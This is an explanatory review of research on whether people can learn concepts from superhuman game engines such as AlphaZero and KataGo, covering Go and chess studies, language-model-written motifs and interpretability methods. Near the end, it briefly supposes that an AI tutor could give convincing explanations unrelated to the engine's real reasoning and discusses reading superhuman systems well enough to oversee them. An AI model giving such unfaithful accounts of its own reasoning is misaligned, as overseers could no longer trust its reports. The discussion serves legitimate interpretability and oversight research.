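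Earlier experiments on teaching chess with computers had stronger designs, although they involved much weaker players. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) randomly assigned 68 people with basic knowledge of chess to four conditions. They played test games before and after instruction on three consecutive days. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared learners who received useful explanations of recommended moves with others who received placebo explanations or none, then tested them on forks and pins.

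A stronger version of the grandmaster experiment would teach each player only some of the concepts but test them on all. Suppose there are six concepts. Half of the players study AlphaZero's solutions for the first three, the other half study the remaining three, and everyone then solves the same 24 new puzzles, four for each concept. The effect of teaching a particular concept is

$$D = \text{score on taught concepts} - \text{score on untaught concepts},$$

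averaged over all the players. General familiarity with AlphaZero's style should raise both scores, so it cancels out. Difficulty cancels out too, because every puzzle counts as taught for one half of the players and untaught for the other. If players scored 47% on the taught concepts and 45% on the untaught ones, nearly all of the improvement would be general. Scores of 47% and 25% would be strong evidence that they had learned the specific concepts.

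An additional group could study an engine's solutions to ordinary positions chosen without concept vectors. Comparing this group with the others would show whether examining AlphaZero's internal representations produced better teaching material than its moves alone.

Such an experiment would need many more than four players. Suppose the true scores are $p_1 = 45\%$ on taught concepts and $p_2 = 35\%$ on untaught ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed in each condition is roughly

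$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 372 .$$

With 12 answers per player in each condition, the study would need 31 players, and more if the effect varies a lot between concepts. The researchers would have to recruit ordinary grandmasters as well as champions. Success would be convincing at any level of player, but failure with somewhat weaker players would not settle what the very best can learn, because Schut and colleagues suspect that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge can learn these concepts from examples alone.

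The test should also include positions in which the concept seems to apply but doesn't. For the queen sacrifice, the researchers could use two positions that differ only in whether Black's pawn is on h6 or h7. A player who has understood the idea should give up the queen only when the pawn is on h6, while a player who has merely become bolder would do so in both positions. The researchers could score each move by how much it reduces the expected result according to a strong engine, and not only by whether it matches AlphaZero's, to avoid penalising good alternatives.

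Researchers should also choose their analysis in advance and publish each player's answers. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), a study of how people pass on what they learn from machines, did both, so both are practical in this kind of research. A second test some weeks later, with new puzzles and no reminder of the solutions, would show whether the players had kept what they learned.

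## What have players learned from engines without looking inside them?

Professional Go players have improved markedly by studying the moves and evaluations of superhuman programs, without access to the programs' internal activations. Elite chess players show no comparable improvement after AlphaZero. Ordinary study with an engine is the baseline for judging concept extraction, but the grandmaster study had no comparison group that learned this way.

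### Move 37

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play its move 37 against Lee Sedol. This figure estimates how often people would choose such a move, not how hard the move is to understand.

The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players rarely did this as high as the fifth line from the edge, because it gives the opponent a lot of territory along the side in return for influence over the centre.

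That trade is easy to describe afterwards, but the same description would fit many bad shoulder hits. Players also had little information to help them work out when the trade is worthwhile. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) note in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* that DeepMind published AlphaGo's moves but not the program, and that players often had heated debates about the reasons for the moves.

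### Better decisions in professional Go

To measure learning across thousands of games, researchers let a superhuman program judge the human moves. The program estimates the chance of winning, $V$, after its own preferred move and after the player's move, and the difference is the gap:

$$\Delta = V(\text{program's move}) - V(\text{player's move}) .$$

If the program's move leaves a 55% chance of winning and the player's move leaves 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points.

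*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of the players' decisions changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat the best players and strong programs became public.

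The study also identified the novel move in each game, the first to produce a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. Novel moves had been coming later in games as the database grew, but after superhuman programs arrived, players began making them earlier. The table shows the average quality of novel and ordinary moves, calculated from the study's regression, in percentage points of winning chance relative to ordinary moves in the earlier period.

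| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, so novel moves went from clearly worse to almost as good. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions. They leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

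Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar gain in the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, 749,190 moves in all. They compared games played before and after February 2017, when the Go program Leela (not the chess program of that name) became the first publicly available program to surpass the best humans. The average gap per move was 2.47 points of winning chance before that date and 0.756 points smaller afterwards, a 30.5% reduction. Over a player's 15 moves, this adds up to about 11 points, although an equal improvement by the opponent cancels it out.

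Professionals everywhere could use Leela at the same time, so Choi and colleagues had no control group. Other comparisons support their explanation. Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, was released in 2015 and brought no improvement, so extra practice against a computer was apparently not enough. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and their win rate against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. The win rate is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a program's evaluation of moves. But young players may have been gaining on older ones for other reasons too, and the estimated gain shrinks to 2.4 percentage points once the analysis allows for other differences.

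### Players in the army

South Korea's compulsory military service provided a better comparison. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analyzes 1.3 million moves from games Korean professionals played against each other from January 2014 to March 2020. Men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and are mostly confined to a base. Some players were therefore in the army when strong programs became available, and had no access to them for at least six months.

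The study also distinguishes between access to an engine's moves and access to its analysis. Players could see AlphaGo's moves from March 2016. From October 2017, they could run the open-source program Leela Zero on any position and get a list of promising moves, each with an estimated winning chance and an expected continuation. Shin and colleagues call this access to the program's "reasoning processes", but it consists of outputs from the search, which players could use without interpreting the network's activations.

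The 2020 version of the study gives the effect sizes, for each player's first 50 moves in a game. Shin and colleagues calculated how much the gap changed for players with access and subtracted the change for players in the army:

| Period | Effect of access on the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| After AlphaGo, before Leela Zero | −0.076 points | 0.133 |
| After Leela Zero | −0.278 points | 0.094 |

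The second effect is statistically significant, and age probably doesn't explain it. The players in the army were young men, and Choi and colleagues found that young players usually gain the most from these programs, so an age effect would have worked in the opposite direction.

Army life might have harmed their play in other ways, for example by leaving less time to study. To check this, Shin and colleagues compared players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, with players who didn't. The difference was 0.081 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18 points, so it was not significant. This rules out a large effect of service but not a modest one.

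Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the programs' reasoning and not from bare moves. This is less certain than the finding that access to an engine helped players. The 95% confidence interval for the AlphaGo period runs from about −0.34 to +0.18 points, so it includes the effect found for Leela Zero. Players also had less material from AlphaGo. DeepMind released 50 of its self-play games in May 2017, whereas a player with Leela Zero could analyse every mistake in their own games. More examples, feedback on one's own moves and the display of alternatives could each explain the difference.

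### Changes in Go openings

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined which standard corner patterns players adopted in professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The most popular pattern of the later period had almost never appeared before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common patterns had been 8–13% for years, then rose to as much as 37%.

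Choi and colleagues also measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the patterns' shares:

$$\text{concentration} = \sum_i s_i^2 .$$

The result rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. If all patterns were equally common, 0.005 would correspond to 200 patterns and 0.05 to 20. Players had replaced a varied set of corner patterns with a smaller set that the programs favoured.

Openings look much more stable in Beheim (2025), *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which covers 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. Beheim classified openings by their first two moves and measured how much their frequencies changed from one year to the next. This rate of change spiked in 2018 and then returned to its level before AlphaGo, which doesn't mean that players went back to their old openings. The variety of first moves rose moderately, but no new family of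 openings appeared. By comparison, new openings multiplied in the early 20th century.

These findings are compatible because they describe different levels of detail. Two games can begin with the same two moves and continue with different corner patterns. Beheim points out that programs trained without human games prefer the same broad opening families as people. Players therefore had little to correct at that level, so the absence of new families is not evidence that they failed to learn.

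### Chess after AlphaZero

AlphaZero's influence on elite chess is easier to find in what players say than in the quality of their moves. In 2019, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" and said his style had become very different. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that from 2018 he clearly favoured active pieces over material and often sacrificed for long-term advantages. He went unbeaten in 125 elite games between July 2018 and October 2020, but the accuracy of his moves, measured by Stockfish 16, did not quite return to its 2012–2013 peak.

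Wider data also show no sudden improvement among the best players. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games of the top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors of each year from 1985 to 2021. The top players' accuracy rose gradually. It correlated at 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine, but two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The best players did not improve after neural network engines appeared, and their accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster games and play from home during the pandemic.

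Chess players had less to learn from the new engines than Go players did. The best older chess engines were already about 200 Elo points stronger than the best humans, and the new ones added fewer than 30 points. In Go, the older engine Crazy Stone was rated about 2000, while the best human was rated almost 4000, so Go players went from having no engine worth learning from to having a superhuman one.

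The accuracy measure could also miss some learning. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game, since players at this level know them from theory, but in Go the gains came mostly early in the game. An average over the remaining moves may also hide a change of style. In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan describe AlphaZero advancing a rook's pawn towards the opponent's king, where it can restrict the king for the rest of the game. A player could adopt this plan and become harder to beat without playing the engine's first choice any more often. Counting such advances would measure adoption, but a player who makes them more often may just be following fashion.

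### Copying a move and grasping its reason

A move that matches a program's choice is weak evidence that the player copied the program. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the programs' choices over 37% of the time. But about 40% of all moves in the 2023 study matched KataGo's first choice, and most of the period it covers predates superhuman programs.

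In that study, Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. The improvement persisted in every test, but looser forms of copying could still explain much of it.

| Moves examined | Result after superhuman programs | How copying could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ from KataGo's first choice | Quality rose | The player copied another program, or KataGo's second choice |
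| Moves 21 to 50, when almost every full sequence is new | Quality rose | The player repeated a memorised corner pattern on a new board |
| Replies just after the opponent leaves KataGo's line | Quality rose | The player had prepared for common deviations |
| Novel moves that differ from KataGo's first choice | They came earlier | The player copied another program |
| Novel moves, with 600,000 moves from games between programs added to the older records | They came earlier | The player had studied lines missing from those games |

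The second row is the most important because a few corner patterns now dominate. *The dual edges of AI* reports that in 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Memorised corners could therefore improve play even when the whole-board position is new. Players also spend less time on these patterns than they used to and more on later stages of the game, which suggests that they prepare the patterns at home.

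Choi and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gap between strong and weak players. The programs don't explain their moves, so a player has to work out what a pattern is for and how to continue after it, and the best players are better at this. Shin Jin-seo's account of his training fits this. He told an interviewer that he looks at a program's suggestions, reviews other positions and tries to understand each move's winning chance. But the best players may just study more, and using the patterns more doesn't show that they understand them better.

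Most of these studies cannot show whether players understood what they took from the engines or only copied it. Counts of openings measure adoption, average gaps measure improvement, and the army comparison shows that access to programs probably caused some of that improvement. The five tests go further by showing that players did more than recite complete lines. Researchers could test understanding more directly with existing game records. A corner pattern can be good on one board and poor on another, depending on the stones elsewhere, so they could compare how often players use a new pattern where KataGo recommends it and where KataGo rejects it. This test would be similar to the proposed chess puzzles in which a queen sacrifice works only if Black's pawn is on h6.

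People can fail to pass on a better solution when they see it without the reasons for it, as an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues shows. They asked 177 people to find the highest-scoring path of eight moves through a small network of points. Players were arranged in chains of eight, and each person watched the previous player's path, then had 15 seconds to enter their own. In half of the chains, an algorithm played second. Unlike most people, it chose paths with a large early loss when they led to a greater reward later. The next person in the chain scored higher, but the gain soon disappeared. People copied solutions less faithfully when these went against their tendency to avoid early losses, much as chess players hesitate to give up material for a distant advantage.

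The participants saw each solution once and could not explore the alternatives. Go professionals can return to the same position as often as they like and see how much worse each alternative is. Their improvement was still visible in 2021, several years after the programs became public.

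## Can the ideas behind engine moves be stated in words?

Language models can write rules that describe some differences between strong and weak lines of play and that hold in new positions. No one has shown that these rules match how an engine chooses a move, and most of them express ideas that players already had.

A grandmaster who learns from examples to find moves like AlphaZero's bishop detour in new positions may still have no rule for when such moves work, so this learning doesn't show whether the ideas behind them can be stated in words.

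A statement needs a different test. Its author must fix the wording before seeing the test positions, and the wording must be precise enough for another person or a program to decide whether the statement is true of a position. The statement should be true where the idea works and false where it doesn't, even in positions that look almost the same. "White has the initiative" is too vague for this test because two strong players may disagree about whether it is true.

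### Motifs written as programs

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev tested language models by asking them why Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each answer had to include a motif, a short program that returns True or False for any position.

The 100 starting positions come from master games. In each, the best move gives an advantage of about one pawn, and an alternative loses it. Stockfish played out several plausible continuations from each position. Good positions are reached by playing the best move and keeping the advantage, while bad positions are reached by playing the alternative. Near misses also begin with the best move, but a later mistake loses the advantage.

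The language model sees four good and four bad positions but no near misses. Its motif then runs on eight new positions of each kind. If $a$ is the share of correct answers in a group, the score is

$$\text{score} = \min\left(a_{\text{good}},\ a_{\text{bad}},\ a_{\text{near miss}}\right) .$$

In one example, Stockfish's top move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the pawn capture and false after the queen capture, so it separates the good positions from the bad ones. But it doesn't explain why the pawn capture is better, because the pawn is still on d6 in the near misses, where the advantage has gone. If the motif were right on all the good and bad positions and wrong on all the near misses, its average accuracy would be 67%, but its score would be zero.

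Language models often produced such brittle motifs when asked directly. One from Anthropic's Fable 5 checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. A better one, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, required an advanced white bishop to attack a square next to Black's king. It scored 87.5%, meaning it was right on at least seven of the eight positions in every group.

### Searching for general motifs first

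Press and Golubev developed a method called BinProp to find motifs that are less tied to one position. A language model proposes a motif, and the method runs it on 100,000 positions in which the side to move is clearly better and 100,000 in which it is clearly worse. The motif's usefulness is

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{True} \mid \text{better}) - \Pr(\text{True} \mid \text{worse}) .$$

"Ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, so its $\Delta$ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps motifs with a $\Delta$ above one percentage point, unless they largely repeat a more useful motif it already has. After 100 proposals, it explains a particular move by selecting up to three motifs that are useful in general and fit the eight example positions.

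The table compares average scores from direct prompting with those from BinProp for four of the eight language models.

| Language model | Chess | Go | Draughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% → 29.6% | 15.9% → 31.4% | 35.5% → 24.1% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% → 29.1% | 19.0% → 30.1% | 42.5% → 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% → 20.5% | 24.5% → 30.0% | 39.3% → 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% → 21.4% | 5.1% → 14.9% | 13.0% → 35.2% |

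BinProp raised the average score of all eight models in chess and Go, although DeepSeek's gain in chess is small enough to be chance. The scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much a method explains. Fable 5's score of 29.6%, for example, does not mean that it explained 29.6% of the moves. A program that answered True or False at random on every position would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of the three shares would average about 35%, which no model reached in either game. Real motifs can score below random answers because they tend to give the same answer on similar positions, so they often fail on a whole group at once.

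Other evidence suggests that the score measures something relevant to chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluation functions from sets of ten motifs, and those built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). It is less clear which parts of BinProp help, since its ranking of motifs that fitted the example positions was no better overall than a random choice among them.

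A motif can also be stated exactly and still be hard to understand. Of Fable 5's 20 chess motifs, 19 combine several ideas. One of them can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, provided that other conditions on material and safety hold. A player who learns that this motif is true still has to find out which of the four applies. This complexity may not be necessary, since two thirds of Opus 5's motifs focus on a single idea and its average score is almost the same as Fable 5's.

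Most of the 192 chess motifs use familiar ideas such as material, the bishop pair and passed pawns. A few are odd, such as one that counts material only on the squares from c3 to f6. No one has shown that any of the motifs is a useful idea that was new to players.

The study also applies BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37. It presents three motifs that are true in a continuation after that move but false in continuations after the three alternatives that KataGo ranks highest. A motif that was true or false at random would show this pattern one time in 16, so about two motifs in a typical Go set of about 30 would show it by chance. The example illustrates the method but does not establish why the move was good.

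### What the titled players judged

Fifteen titled chess players, from national masters to international masters, compared explanations from BinProp with those from direct prompting. Each question showed two positions and asked which text better explained why one position was better for White or Black. The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 answers. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, which would mean no preference.

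On questions where all the players agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%, with an interval from 48.4% to 94.7%. The rise adds little evidence, because dropping the questions that divided the players pushes the percentage away from 50% even if the explanations are no clearer. BinProp was also compared with a weak alternative, since direct prompting had produced many brittle motifs.

Press and Golubev don't claim that an explanation matches the engine's own reasoning, and neither the players nor the score tested whether it does. BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations but never examines its network. Suppose one engine chooses a move because it restricts a knight, and another chooses the same move because a long calculation shows that it wins a pawn. If both engines give the same evaluations, BinProp will produce the same explanation for both. A motif can therefore be true,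 general and helpful to a player without describing either engine's reason for the move.

### Readable rules for tactics

Programs can also learn rules in formal logic, which people can read line by line. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) adapted seven rules from a 1992 pattern-learning system. Each rule describes a pattern and suggests a move. The fork rule, for example, suggests a move after which one piece attacks both the king and another piece.

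The seven rules were tested on 325,830 positions from Lichess games by measuring how much worse their suggested moves were than an engine's top move. Five of the rules did better than random moves when evaluated with Maia, a network that imitates players rated about 1100, but all seven did worse than random when evaluated with Stockfish 14.

The comparison is not quite fair, because random moves were scored on all positions and each rule only where it applied. A bad move may do more damage in a position where forks are possible. But a readable rule can clearly still lead to poor moves. The published definition of the fork leaves out whether the opponent can capture the forking piece, which is one of the first things a player would check.

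A companion paper, *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026), describes rules learned from 1,297 moves by beginners. The rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, again as measured with Stockfish. Because they came from beginners, they can't reveal what a superhuman engine has learned. Neither paper tested whether people could understand or use the rules.

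### Commentary guided by concept vectors

The methods so far work from moves and evaluations. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, drew on a chess network's activations to write commentary. For each of Stockfish 8's handwritten concepts, they took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 5% of 200,000 positions and fitted a linear classifier to the activations of a late layer of Leela. The classifier gives a concept vector $v_c$. If $h$ is the network's activations before a move and $h'$ its activations afterwards, the move changes the concept's score by

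$$v_c^\top h' - v_c^\top h .$$

The concepts with the largest changes go into a prompt for the language model GPT-4o, along with the engine's evaluation. If king safety changes most, for instance, the model should write about the king.

Five club-level players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the comments scored 0.60 for correctness, against 0.43 for GPT-4o with only the engine's evaluation and 0.62 for comments that people had written on a chess website. The concepts reduced some kinds of error but not others:

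| Share of comments with this error | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal move or nonexistent piece | 28% | 20% |
| Misjudged immediate advantage | 40% | 26% |
| Misjudged long-term advantage | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong overall evaluation | 30% | 34% |

The method's prompt also lists every attack on an opposing piece, which may explain some of the improvement in the first two rows. The comments did not become more accurate about long-term advantages, where people are most likely to have something to learn from engines.

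This is the closest existing link between a network's internal concepts and written explanations, but it covers only the concepts that Stockfish 8's programmers defined. It also does not establish that a concept caused the move. For example, capturing a piece changes the material score even if the engine captured it to open a line. When Press and Golubev converted such commentary into motifs, using Fable 5 as the language model, it scored 5.1%, only slightly above direct prompting.

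### Interactions among Go stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for explanations in the way KataGo's evaluation depends on combinations of stones. They selected ten stones in a position and ran the network on all 1,024 combinations of keeping or removing them. If $v(T)$ is White's advantage when only the selected stones in $T$ remain, the interaction of a group $S$ is

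$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T) .$$

The interaction between two stones is the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting each stone's separate effect. Suppose White's advantage is 0 without either stone, 0.2 with only the first, 0.1 with only the second and 1.0 with both. The interaction is $1.0 - 0.2 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.7$. This type of interaction takes effect only if every stone in the group is present. Zhou and colleagues added a second type that takes effect if at least one is present.

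Together, the interactions closely reproduced the network's evaluations of all the combinations, as expected with about 2,000 possible interactions and only 1,024 evaluations to reproduce. The more informative result is that over 90% of the interactions were small. But a single position usually still had 100 to 250 important ones, which the researchers considered too many to teach.

They therefore looked for smaller groups of stones that recur in many interactions and assigned a value to 50 of them with guidance from professional Go players. Some values made sense to the players. In one position, adding a certain stone to a group of three lowered the group's value, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. In the same position, however, they could not explain why stones 6, 7 and 8 together favoured White (+1.00) while stones 3, 6 and 7 favoured Black (−1.15).

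The puzzling values might reflect knowledge that people lack, or they might come from the method. Removing stones creates positions that would rarely or never occur in a game, and the network's evaluations may be unreliable there. Zhou and colleagues found and corrected for one such distortion, which occurred when one colour had far more stones than the other. Their paper's full title includes the words "let people learn", but they did not test whether anyone played better after studying the groups. The professionals who interpreted the results were also co-authors.

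### Do written explanations help people play?

A direct test of an explanation is whether it improves a reader's moves. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave 30 university students puzzles from a chess book for children, with or without a description of the solution. Some descriptions came from the book, and OpenAI's language model o3 wrote the others from a small tree of Stockfish's best moves and the opponent's main replies.

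The students' score was the estimated chance of winning from the position they reached. In the main test, the opponent could choose whichever of Stockfish's three best replies caused the student the most trouble. In an easier version, the opponent always played Stockfish's best reply.

| Description | Three possible replies | Best reply only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| From the book | 0.531 | 0.573 |
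| Written by o3 | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

In the main test, the book's descriptions closed about a third of the gap to perfect play, and o3's closed about a quarter. O3's helped more than the book's when the opponent followed the expected line, but slightly less when the opponent could deviate from it. The o3 descriptions apparently conveyed the moves better than the idea behind them, although the differences are small.

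In a separate test with o3 as the player, naming the concepts in a puzzle, such as a fork, made almost no difference to the score, which was 0.611 with the names and 0.622 without them. A written account of the engine's lines raised it to 0.813, and the lines themselves raised it to 0.851. Most of a short plan can therefore be put into words, but a concept's name does not specify which moves to make.

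The descriptions were specific to each puzzle, so a student could follow them without learning anything that applies to other puzzles. To test whether a concept could be stated in words, Cui and colleagues would have had to give students one description and then several new positions, only some of which it fits.

### New words for machine concepts

Existing words may be a poor fit for what a machine has learned. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed coining new ones. They give move 37 as an example of a move whose general idea people do not yet understand. They argue that a new word would let people refer to such an idea before they fully understand it and remind them that it may differ from the nearest human concept.

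Hewitt and colleagues argue that a long description in ordinary words is a poor substitute for a name, because long descriptions are hard to combine. Someone without the word "house" could describe one each time, but would struggle to form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to name an idea that people already grasp, but it does not explain how they come to grasp it. Without a reliable test, two players could also use the same name differently and not notice.

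The experiments used a language model called Gemma, not a game engine. They added new words to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word stood for answers that are good by Gemma's own ratings. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when prompts used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word influenced the model, but the experiment did not test whether people learned what makes an answer good by Gemma's ratings.

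In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked the model to describe its new words in English. They then replaced each word with its description and measured how much of the intended effect remained:

$$\frac{\text{score with the description} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}} .$$

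Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words achieved 92% of the effect on average and long descriptions 83%. The first one-word synonym the model offered achieved 25%. This tests a stated concept because the description has to work on new questions.

However, the reader in this test is a machine. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in a single sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and shortened the answers of another model, Gemini. A person would not guess that "lack" means "brief". Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An explanation of a chess concept could likewise help another program find the right moves while meaning nothing to a human player.

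The method can't be applied directly to AlphaZero, which takes board positions as input and has no vocabulary to extend. Researchers could instead train a new word in a language model that understands chess positions, using positions that match one of AlphaZero's concept vectors and similar positions that don't. They could then ask the model to describe what the word means and have people use the description to sort new positions. No one appears to have tried this.

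### A model that teaches and asks questions

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and other researchers also propose that a model teach people through conversation, working out what they already know and adapting to it, rather than give them a finished explanation. In their hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model teaches a concept called "super_chess_37". It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, sets puzzles for that weakness and answers questions.

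This would address a limitation of the grandmaster experiment, in which the players could not ask why a similar move would fail. But the proposal contains no experiment, and the AlphaZero tutor does not exist. The proposal also acknowledges that models often cannot explain their own behavior correctly, and that the approach depends on the model being cooperative. A fluent tutor could give a convincing reason that has nothing to do with the engine's calculation. Its explanations would therefore need to be tested like any others, on new positions and, where possible, by intervening on the engine's network.

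Conversations are also hard to evaluate because every learner takes a different path. The proposal suggests using language models as stand-ins for students during development, but a tutor tuned on simulated students could become better at teaching machines than at teaching people. In Cui and colleagues' main test, o3 gained more from descriptions written by o3, while people gained slightly more from those in the book.

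## How far do results from board games apply to other superhuman systems?

Results from board games make it more likely that people will find some familiar concepts in other superhuman systems. They are weak evidence that people could read such systems well enough to oversee them. The hopeful argument from AlphaZero to other systems runs as follows:

1. AlphaZero taught itself to play better than any person, and its network holds human concepts.
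2. People can learn some of its further concepts.
3. Other superhuman systems resemble AlphaZero in the respects that matter for reading them.
4. Therefore, people will be able to read the representations of those systems well enough to oversee them.

The first premise is true if "holds" means that probes can decode the concepts. The second has less support, because the grandmaster experiment had no control group and the filters kept only concepts that another network could learn. Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people might be able to read some concepts but not enough of them.

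### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who was then at OpenAI, conjectured that networks become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder beyond it. The published account is Hubinger's (2019) *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which he wrote after long discussions with Olah but presents as an interpretation.

Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to read because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Somewhat larger models are confusing because, according to Olah, they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on muddled approximations. More powerful models have clearer concepts. For example, he finds the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet. He expects this trend to continue until models reach roughly human-level performance, after which he expects them to use "still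 crisp but now quite alien concepts".

Results from chess support the rising part of Olah's curve, since probes decoded most human concepts better as AlphaZero improved. They hardly test the falling part, because the networks that researchers probe are not clearly beyond human level without search. Those networks belong near the top of the curve, where Olah would expect human concepts anyway.

The conjecture also leaves open what people could do with a crisp but alien concept. A method such as sparse features might isolate the concept even if it had no name, and people might then learn it from examples, as Schut and colleagues hoped. Hubinger suggests that the fall might not happen if the overseer were "amplified", for example by AI assistance. But people who relied on an assistant to interpret another system would also need a way to check the assistant.

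### Would other systems learn the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect so. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

- *Abstractability:* for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to distant parts of the world.
- *Human-compatibility:* these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
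- *Convergence:* a wide variety of minds and learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for instance, has a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox.

Wentworth describes the natural abstraction hypothesis as an empirical claim that still needs testing. One proposed test is to train a system in an environment with known abstractions and then look for them inside the system. Research on AlphaZero comes close to this test, with chess theory supplying the known abstractions. The results support convergence between human and machine concepts, at least for the simpler ones.

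Much of the case for abstractability rests on a feature that chess lacks. In a gas, chaotic motion wipes out almost all information about individual molecules, so only quantities such as the total energy matter elsewhere. Chess has no such process, and whether a pawn is on h6 or h7 can decide whether a queen sacrifice works several moves later. A system that models the physical world may therefore have more use for short summaries than a chess network has, which counts in favour of the hopeful argument.

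However, agents with the same task do not always form the same concepts. Traditional navigators in the Pacific islands tracked a voyage by imagining a third island and following its bearing against the stars. Some Western anthropologists, used to maps drawn from above, mistook this island for an emergency refuge. We also can't settle the question by studying today's language and image models, because their human concepts may come from the text and pictures people made.

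### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. Two agents assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Each agent's latent has to account for everything the two observations have in common. For a latent $\Lambda$, this condition is called mediation:

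$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) .$$

Once an agent knows $\Lambda$, one observation provides no further information about the other. The latent is *natural* if it also satisfies a second condition, redundancy:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) .$$

Either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$. For example, $\Lambda$ could be the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so either one is enough to work it out, and their molecules have nothing else in common.

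The theorem states that an agent can be sure its latent $\Lambda$ is a function of the other agent's latent if, and only if, $\Lambda$ is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because the other agent's latent must contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Each observation reveals $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ is part of that shared information and the other agent's latent determines it. To see why naturalness is necessary, suppose the other agent uses either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent. Both choices satisfy mediation, and $\Lambda$ is a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

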